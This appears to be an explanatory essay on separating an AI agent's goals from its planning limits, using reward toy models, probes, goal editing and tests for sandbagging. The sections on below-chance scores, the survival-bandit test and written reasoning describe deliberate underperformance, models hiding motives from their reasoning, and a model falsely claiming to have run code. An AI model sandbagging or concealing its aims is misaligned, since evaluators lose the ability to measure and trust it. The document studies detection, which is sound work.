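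The bonus raises B's total under R' from 0.1 to 0.4, which is more than A's 0.3. An agent that looks one step ahead doesn't see the bonus, and the agent that doubts B's payment values the improved path at 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

Varying an agent's resources can rule out combinations of a goal and a planner, but not a goal alone. If the agent switches to B when it gains a second step of lookahead, it can't both have R' and add up its rewards correctly. But it could still have R', because its planner could seek the highest immediate reward when it looks one step ahead and the lowest total when it looks two. That planner is absurd, but the reversed pair in the last row is less contrived, and adding resources will never distinguish it from the original pair because both make the same choices at every budget.

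An agent that keeps taking A could still have R, because it may look only one step ahead however much time it gets. Or it may have R' and also lack resources, in which case it takes B only with both the extra lookahead and the bonus. An evaluator should therefore try the changes together as well as separately.

A good result at one budget is also weak evidence about results at larger ones. Suppose an agent values B as its principal does, but would get 1.5 from the third step of path C, where the principal loses 0.5. The agent takes A with one step of lookahead, B with two and C with three. An evaluator who stops at two steps will conclude that better planning makes this agent more useful.

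### Planning resources in practice

For a language model, the usual planning resource is a budget of *tokens*, the pieces of text it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest they tested.

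| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

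When a model solves a task only with a larger token budget, its earlier failure doesn't show that it can't solve the task or that it lacked the goal of solving it. This inference assumes that the extra tokens changed only how much the model could plan.

A flat score is harder to interpret. On a long cybersecurity exercise with 32 milestones, the scores of both the oldest and the newest model tested leveled off. McFadyen and colleagues think the older model's score probably leveled off because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer model's because it had already completed most of the exercise. They also warn that a flat score may reflect the software around the model or the way it had to spend its tokens.

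The evaluator may also have stopped adding resources too soon. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compared low, medium and high reasoning budgets on 161 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3 percent on low, 34.2 percent on medium and 55.9 percent on high. An evaluator who tested only low and medium would have concluded that more reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8, 61.5 and 60.2 percent on the same settings, so more reasoning of this kind probably wouldn't fix most of its remaining failures. Those failures could still come from another kind of inability or from a different goal.

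### Changed incentives

The bonus at the fork works as a test only if the agent values it and the evaluator knows roughly how much. Most people will work harder for money, but there is no equally obvious incentive for a language model. Evaluators can try encouragement, but if it has no effect, they don't know whether the model was already performing as well as it could or the encouragement didn't motivate it.

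An independent estimate of the model's ability helps here. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked eight models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent each time. In a separate task, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that task to simulate how tall a tower each model would build if it measured just as carefully when building. They then calculated

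goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) / (predicted height − random height).

Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimeters, the model could average 17 given how well it measures, and its actual towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measuring skill allows.

Most of the models scored below 1 on this task, and they took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its towers remained far below the predicted height.

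These models are old, but the method is still useful because it rules out a specific inability. If a model measures accurately when measuring is its only task, a lack of measuring skill doesn't explain its poor towers. The method assumes that the model can recognize how the smaller task fits into the larger one, and that smaller tasks don't need more motivation than larger ones. It also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. As Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be competently pursuing the goal of a short answer.

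Evaluators can also change what consequences a model expects from its score. This matters for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares a model's answers when questions seem ordinary with its answers when it believes they belong to a test of dangerous abilities. It counts only questions that the same model answered correctly in the ordinary condition, so ignorance of the answers can't explain a large drop.

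Some drop is likely because models don't always give the same answer twice. If a model answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, it will get only about 80 percent of the selected questions right on a second attempt, whatever it believes about them. Repeating the test under the ordinary condition shows how much of the drop comes from this variation. The comparison also assumes that the model accepts what it has learned about the test and that the new description doesn't confuse it. As *Propensities Please* acknowledges, a drop shows that the model tends to underperform under certain beliefs, not that it did so on any particular earlier test.

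### Hints, feedback and demonstrations

A hint is most informative when it supplies one missing piece of information and leaves the agent to work out the rest. Telling an agent that B always delivers its reward helps only if the agent had doubted this, already wants the reward and can plan far enough ahead. Advice to take B is much less informative, because an agent trained to follow advice may take B whatever its goals. Even the first hint works only if the agent understands and believes it.

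McFadyen and colleagues tested a minimal form of help. They let models submit many answers and, in one condition, told them whether each was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. They removed the multiple-choice questions so the models couldn't find the answer just by eliminating options. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a question as solved if any submission is correct.

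The difference between 25.2 and 9.3 suggests that the models could often find the right answer but had trouble judging when they had found it. It is not much evidence about their goals. A model whose goal is the right answer and a model whose goal is only the evaluator's approval will both try again after being told they were wrong, because under this kind of feedback the same submission achieves either goal.

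A demonstration raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent at the fork watches another agent take B and then takes B itself. It may have learned what reward B gives, or it may just be copying. The evaluator can check this with a second demonstration, in which the other agent takes B at a fork where B is the worse path. An agent that has R and has learned to compare the rewards won't follow, while an agent that copies will take B again.

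### Further training

Evaluators also train an agent on the task to see whether it improves. On the fork, enough training will make almost any agent take B. The short-sighted agent may learn to look further ahead, and the agent with R' may come to value B more. Eventual success therefore doesn't show what the agent could do or what it wanted before training, but the amount of training it needed is better evidence.

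*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two effects of post-training: *elicitation*, which makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, and *creation*, which expands what it can do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formalizes a similar distinction between teaching a model something new and eliciting what it has already learned.

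The amount of information in the training examples gives a rough check on whether a model learned from them or already had the knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model on the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, and its score on 1,000 other questions rises from 50 to 90 percent. The 50 answers contain at most 50 bits, far too few to specify the correct answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. Most of that knowledge must have been in the model already, unless one short rule answers them all. A model that needs 100,000 examples to improve may have learned the task from them.

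Neither result explains why the model did badly before training. It may have misunderstood the format, not had a habit of checking its work, or not been trying. If training on a few examples is enough for it to do well, it did not lack the underlying ability.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for tendencies instead of abilities, using how easily a model can be trained. They built five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had an unwanted behavior, such as leaving out clear risks, that appeared only in certain circumstances, and the other was a control. Ten standard prompting techniques failed to distinguish the two models in a pair.

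The researchers then trained both models in each pair on open examples of the behavior, but let the training change only a small, random fraction of the adjustable parameters. When that fraction was 5 percent, the model that already had the behavior showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The difference disappeared when training could change too many parameters, because both models learned the behavior, and neither learned it when training could change too few.

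They also tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier study needed a large search to find prompts that triggered this behavior. Training 5 percent of the model's parameters produced 64 percent as much of the behavior as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the earlier search had failed to find.

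A behavior can also be easy to learn because it is simple, so the method needs other models or other behaviors for comparison. Of the five behaviors, completing only part of a long task is the closest to the failures that evaluators find hard to interpret. With 5 percent of the parameters, all five models with hidden behaviors struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit. When the method succeeds, it shows that a model is close to behaving in a certain way, but not whether the model does so because of a goal, a habit or a mistaken belief.

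### Scores below chance

Forensic psychologists have long had to distinguish people who can't do something from people who pretend they can't. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who claimed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about 0.1 percent of the time.

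The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice test for an AI model. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the average, and guessing would produce a score of 12 or lower about once in 1,000 tests. Such a score suggests that the model knows many of the answers and avoids them.

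Guessing doesn't always give 25 percent. Suppose the correct answer is A for 40 questions and B, C and D for 20 each. A model that guesses B every time gets 20 percent. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model's answers are unrelated to the correct ones, its expected score can't fall below the share of the rarest letter in the answer key. In the paper's four-option test, this floor was 23.7 percent. When asked for low scores, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 3 of 250 questions correctly, or 1.2 percent.

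They call such a score a certificate that the model used the right answer to avoid it, though not proof of intent. Even this claim is too strong without a further check. A mistake in the answer key could give a nearly perfect model a score near zero, and a model that shares a popular misconception could reliably pick a tempting wrong answer. Both explanations are implausible for Claude and Gemini, because they had answered about 97 percent of the same questions correctly under normal instructions. Without a baseline like this, an evaluator has to check the answer key and the questions.

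A score at or above chance on a forced-choice test does not show whether a person is feigning an impairment. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) notes that many feigners answer at random, so the test misses them.

Checking for below-chance scores can also miss language models that underperform on purpose. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects, with 500 questions per subject. Random guessing would score 10 percent. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent. Two of the models mostly kept the answers they had given under normal instructions. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose options E and F 58 percent of the time, apparently with little regard to their content.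 On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than under normal instructions.

The two models that barely responded had the knowledge needed to score below chance. When Cacioli asked them for the least likely answer, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4 percent. The test therefore detects deliberate underperformance only when a model avoids correct answers.

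A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the options to different positions. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time, but on individual questions it kept the same letter only 37 percent of the time, below the 50 percent that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation. A sudden preference for certain positions could therefore be a useful warning sign, but only one model showed it clearly, and nobody knows how often other unusual instructions would produce it. Such a preference also doesn't show that the model knows the answers, since a model that doesn't know them can favor E too.

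An evaluator can compare a low score with the scores of people who really are impaired. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one from a pair. Guessing gives about 25 correct answers on average, but a psychologist may suspect malingering at 45 or below, because people with real memory problems find the task easier than it looks.

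The equivalent for AI is to compare the model with a naturally weaker one. Gan and colleagues did this with a model whose score they had deliberately reduced. Both models got about three quarters of the questions right, but on the hardest third, the model with the reduced score got 41 percent right and the naturally weaker one got 15 percent. Someone who really lacks skill usually fails the hard questions first.

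This comparison assumes that the weaker model shows what honest failure looks like, which is doubtful for models with unusual mixtures of strengths. It also depends on the task, since the reduced model's errors closely matched the weaker model's when the models had to write calls to software tools. A 2025 auditing study by the UK AI Security Institute found that accuracy alone did not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

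### A test based on the agent's incentives

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a statistical test that uses only a sequence of scores. The test is based on a model of the agent's incentives, in which the agent faces 50 tasks that measure dangerous abilities. Each task is scored from 0 to 90, with higher scores for more dangerous responses. If the total reaches a limit, the evaluators withdraw the agent. Otherwise they release it to act without supervision for a certain number of further steps. The agent's reward is its danger score, both during and after the evaluation.

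In each task, the agent chooses among five actions with average scores from 2.4 to 78.4. An agent that considers only the current task would always choose the most dangerous action, but an agent that also considers the steps after release may do better by choosing a less dangerous action. Dyer and colleagues calculate the best policy for the second kind of agent.

The test then compares two explanations of the observed scores:

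probability of the scores if the agent is incompetent / probability of the scores if it is strategic.

The incompetent agent always takes the safest action, which scores 0 with probability 0.95 and 70 with probability 0.01. Suppose at some point the strategic agent would take the second most dangerous action, which scores 0 with probability 0.1 and 70 with probability 0.6. A score of 70 is then 60 times as likely from the strategic agent, while a score of 0 is 9.5 times as likely from the incompetent one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for the observed scores across all the tasks gives the overall weight of evidence.

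If the strategic agent's best choice is also the safest action, both explanations give every score the same probability, so the task provides no evidence for either. This happens more often when the limit is strict. In simulations with a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, however long the agent expected to be free afterwards. With a limit of 100 points and 100 steps of expected freedom, it barely separated them.

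The agent's best policy depends on the limit it thinks is in force, how long it expects to act freely and what it values, none of which an evaluator can read from the scores. An agent that has other goals, or expects the test, may not follow the calculated policy. The results depend just as much on how the test describes honest incompetence. Suppose an agent does its best but can manage only the fourth most dangerous action, which averages 25 points. It will score 10 on about a quarter of the tasks, whereas the assumed incompetent agent does so on 1 percent. The test may then classify an honest agent of modest ability as strategic, because neither of the two explanations it compares is true.

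## What the agent's internals and training history add

Someone who can read an agent's program can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit its behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only one, the other two tens, would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call his bet, in which case the player with the better hand wins the money, or fold and let Bob have it.

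When Alice calls, she may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to attract Bob and expect to lose, hoping that a big win will flatter him. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

| | Expects to win | Expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Her call rules out two of the four combinations of beliefs and preferences. But as *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out, it doesn't rule out any individual belief or preference.

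Armstrong and Mindermann then write two programs that Alice might be following. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5. The second estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 0.5. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone reading them would say that Alice wants money if she is following the first and that she wants Bob if she is following the second.

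We could also watch what a human Alice does at other times. After glimpsing a weak hand in Bob's cards, she would call if she wanted the money and fold if she wanted him to win. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later essay by Armstrong, argues that this works only because we already make strong assumptions about how people behave. An agent could want Bob to win and still act like the money-seeking Alice in every situation, though it wouldn't be human as we understand the word.

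### What a variable means

Reading the program helps only if its variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Renaming the variables doesn't change what the program does. The second program calls when a variable named "chance of winning" is below 0.5, and that variable falls as Bob looks more confident. But suppose Alice thinks Bob looks confident only when he is bluffing. A low value then means that she expects to win, and the same code describes an Alice who wants the money.

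Armstrong suggests in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* that a variable's connections to other things can justify its label. For example, after Bob reveals a strong hand, the program might lower the number it assigns to the manner he had shown. The number might also rise when Alice's own cards are better. Either connection makes it more reasonable to treat the number as an estimate of her chance of winning. An observer can check both by running the program on hands where Bob's cards are known. Treating the number this way still takes some charity, but only toward one part of the program, whose output the observer can compare with the facts.

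A part that learns badly is harder to label. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" so that Alice will pick "dolphin". Her program picks "New York" because its map of Bob's associations is wrong, and every correction makes the map worse. We could relabel it as a map of what Bob doesn't associate, and then Alice would seem to be losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks we might still say that she is trying to win if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob that her program uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him. So even in a program a few lines long, the evidence that distinguishes a false belief in one part from a contrary goal may come from the other parts.

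### How many labels an observer needs

Suppose a program has two modules that both receive observations and send their output to a third, which picks the action. One may hold beliefs and the other goals, but they are connected in the same way, so the wiring doesn't show which is which. We could often tell them apart by requiring goals to change more slowly than beliefs, but that adds an assumption about what a goal is.

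*How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* likewise argues that even the complete internal structure of a person's brain doesn't determine their preferences. One reader replied that he knows his own preferences, so the information must be in his brain. Armstrong answered that an observer would still need to be told how to find it. Access to the brain would help, because someone could point out a pleasure center or a part that retrieves memories, and the observer would then probably need fewer labels.

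Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how many labels a system would need. In the optimistic case, it can generalize from a few labelled examples, such as the statement that anchoring is a bias, and then learn from everything people have written about their motives, including psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, a few examples don't show where the categories end. Armstrong regards anchoring as formally very close to a taste and quite different from hindsight bias, so a system that learned the category "bias" from anchoring might make large mistakes about unlabelled cases. A more intelligent system would have the same trouble, because it would still lack labels.

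A reader of that essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, so the difference may reveal a bias. This could reduce the number of labels, but someone still has to decide that approval is the better guide.

An observer doesn't need certainty about the planner to learn something about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy π, given a reward function R, as

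P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. The left side is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. At the fork, suppose we initially consider R and R' equally likely, and think there is an 80 percent chance that the agent looks one step ahead and a 20 percent chance that it looks two. The agent then takes path A with probability 0.8 under R and 1 under R', so seeing it take A lowers the probability of R to 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent. If the chance of one-step planning were only 10 percent, the probability of R would fall to 0.1/1.1, or 9 percent. Evidence from inside an agent, or from its training, can help us choose P(p).

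### Beliefs and plans inside a language model

Each layer of a neural network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. These numbers are unlabeled, so to find out what they represent, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the activations.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text. A probe identified the contents of about 75 percent of the squares from activations recorded before the model began to reason. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map, which might be the model's own picture of the grid. An average of 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were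 among the best moves on the decoded one. They concluded that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion takes the goal as given and fills in the missing assumption about the planner by supposing that the model takes the best route to the goal square on the decoded map. The results give some reason to doubt this, because a model acting on the decoded map should make moves that fit that map better than the real grid. Instead, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87 percent on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map is too precise, because it puts the goal on a single square when the activations indicate only a rough area. When they allowed several possible goal squares, the moves fit the decoded map better than the real grid. But with more possible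 goals, more moves count as optimal, so some improvement was bound to occur.

They also tried to decode the model's plans, which could help us tell a short-sighted agent from a far-sighted one. The best probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66 percent of the time, using activations from just after the model had reasoned. Activations from before the reasoning worked better for sequences of five or more moves, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because a model walking along a corridor will usually keep going, and a probe can learn this without finding any plan.

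A probe can correctly decode information that the model does not use. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move.

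In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate three causes of failure in the same model: false beliefs, the wrong values, and a failure to act on its beliefs and values. They recorded 3,194 decisions in a grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to measure the model's beliefs, but inferred its values from its moves, assuming that it was noisily rational and compared only the squares it could reach next. The method therefore still depends on an assumption about how the model plans, which knowledge of its internals might have replaced. The inferred values predicted 45.2 percent of new moves after reasoning and 29.2 percent before it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. If the inferred values disagree with what the model does, those values may well be wrong.

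Okcu and colleagues also report three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when they asked it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These cases don't depend on the inferred values, but they are still ambiguous, because the question may have led the model to use information about the wall that it hadn't used when choosing its move.

### Changing a robot's goal

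An experimenter who can change an agent's goal without changing anything else can observe the same planner acting on a second reward function, which is impossible by watching the agent alone. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tried this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Their simulated scene allowed ten different tasks. They measured how the activations for one instruction differed on average from those for another, then added this difference while the robot was working under the first instruction. When they added it at layer 8, at the words of the instruction, the robot carried out the other task in 12 of 18 attempts.

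Similar edits at layers 12 to 20 failed in all 158 attempts. To redirect the robot from a later layer, the researchers had to replace activations at every part of each movement command, which worked in 15 of 18 attempts at layer 24. If they made the change only once, the later parts of the command could still draw on the original instruction.

The successful edits changed what the robot did without destroying its skill, so they are better evidence of a separate goal than any record of its behavior. But they had roughly the same effect as a new instruction, and they may only have switched the robot from one learned routine to another. When the researchers told it to carry out tasks with new combinations of objects and places, it sometimes performed a similar task from its training instead. For instance, it put the bowl on the stove when told to put the cream cheese there.

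Srivastava and Aqlan also trained a probe to detect the robot's goal, but it seems to have detected which task the instruction mentioned. They trained it on ordinary runs, in which the robot either completed the task in its instruction or stalled, so any task it completed was also the one the instruction named. The researchers then told the robot not to do a task. It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25, and the probe indicated the forbidden task in both groups. Another probe could detect the word "not", perfectly at layer 4 and less reliably in later layers, but the word had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out.

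The goal probe was more useful when the researchers changed the instruction partway through a run. The robot followed the new instruction only 35 percent of the time. When researchers compared a run in which it ignored the change with one in which it complied, using the same two tasks, the probe gave the first run a higher warning score 88 percent of the time. A probe that used only the camera image and the instruction did so 87 percent of the time, so access to the model's internals added no detectable benefit in this test.

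Interpreting probes and edits requires assuming that the decoded quantity plays the role its label suggests, rather than making an assumption about planning. Researchers can check this without knowing how well the agent plans, by altering the quantity and by finding cases where two possible labels predict different readings, as with the word "not".

Even if we could decode a goal from an agent's internals, it might not be the agent's own, as a reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* noted. When we imagine someone else's point of view, our brains represent that person's goals. A language model often has to predict what other people would want or say, so a goal decoded from its activations may belong to the user or to a fictional character. To attribute the goal to the model, we would also have to show that it guides the model's own actions across many situations.

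### Written reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. If the agent at the fork writes that B pays more in total but that it cares only about the first payment, its choice seems to come from its goals rather than a planning limitation. This assumes that the text describes what actually determines the choice. That isn't always true, as we saw when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should repeat its measurements and then didn't.

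Okcu and colleagues interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Across 1,276 decisions, its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. For 753 of these, they could identify where the text announced a choice. In all but one, the model's preference had settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens.

The reasoning written before the model's preference settled may still have produced that preference. Okcu and colleagues found support for this when they gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision. Its moves followed the transplanted text, whereas the edits they tried on its activations during reasoning gave them little control. The second half of the reasoning is weaker evidence of motive, since by then the model may only be justifying a choice it won't change.

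We can test whether a stated reason affects the agent's choice by editing it. Suppose the agent at the fork writes that it will take A because B's second payment probably won't arrive. We replace this with a statement that the payment is certain and let the agent continue. If it still takes A, its stated doubt did not keep it from B. If it switches to B, the doubt probably mattered, although the agent may be following whatever is written. We can test for that by inserting an equally confident statement that favors a path the agent has good reason to avoid.

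This test requires no assumption about how far ahead the agent looks, but it can only examine the reasons the agent writes down, and the agent may leave some out. If developers penalize a model for writing about a forbidden aim, the model may stop writing about the aim but still have it. The absence of a bad motive from the reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence than its presence, though its presence also needs checking.

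### What the agent was trained to do

An agent may acquire a different goal from the one its training rewarded if both goals earned the same reward during training. The CoinRun agents showed this when they ran past the coin to the end of the level. A developer who trained an agent with reward function R therefore can't safely conclude that the agent now has R as its goal.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 forks and rewards it according to the total payment on the path it takes. At 900 of them, the path with the higher first payment also has the higher total. An agent might choose by first payment alone because it wants the highest total but looks only one step ahead, or because it looks further ahead but values only the first payment. Either way, it will choose the better path 90 percent of the time. If the trained agent does so 99 percent of the time, we can rule out both explanations.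 If it does so 90 percent of the time, both remain possible, and we can't use the record of rewards to decide between them, because both kinds of agent would have earned the same reward at every fork.

The training data can still show what an agent had a chance to learn. None of the ten instructions used to fine-tune OpenVLA for its tasks contained a negation. It probably did the forbidden tasks because it had not learned how "not" should affect its actions, and we need not suppose that it wanted to disobey. The robot's behavior during the tests could not have shown this, so the training history is independent evidence of a limitation.

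In other cases, the training history suggests where a behavior came from but not what the training produced in the agent. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids that had no door, so the key was useless. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward it. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such training could have given the model a liking for keys, a false belief that it would need one later, or a habit of approaching them.

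Developers can test whether training instills the goal it rewards by training again with a different reward. For instance, they could reward one copy of an agent for the total payment at each fork and another for the first payment alone. If both copies choose by the first payment, rewarding the total did not teach the agent to consider later payments, which suggests that agents trained this way have trouble looking ahead. If only the copy rewarded for the first payment chooses that way, the training method can teach an agent to pursue the total, and limited lookahead becomes a less likely explanation when an otherwise similar agent ignores later payments. Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers may have to compare smaller models and assume that larger ones learn the same way.
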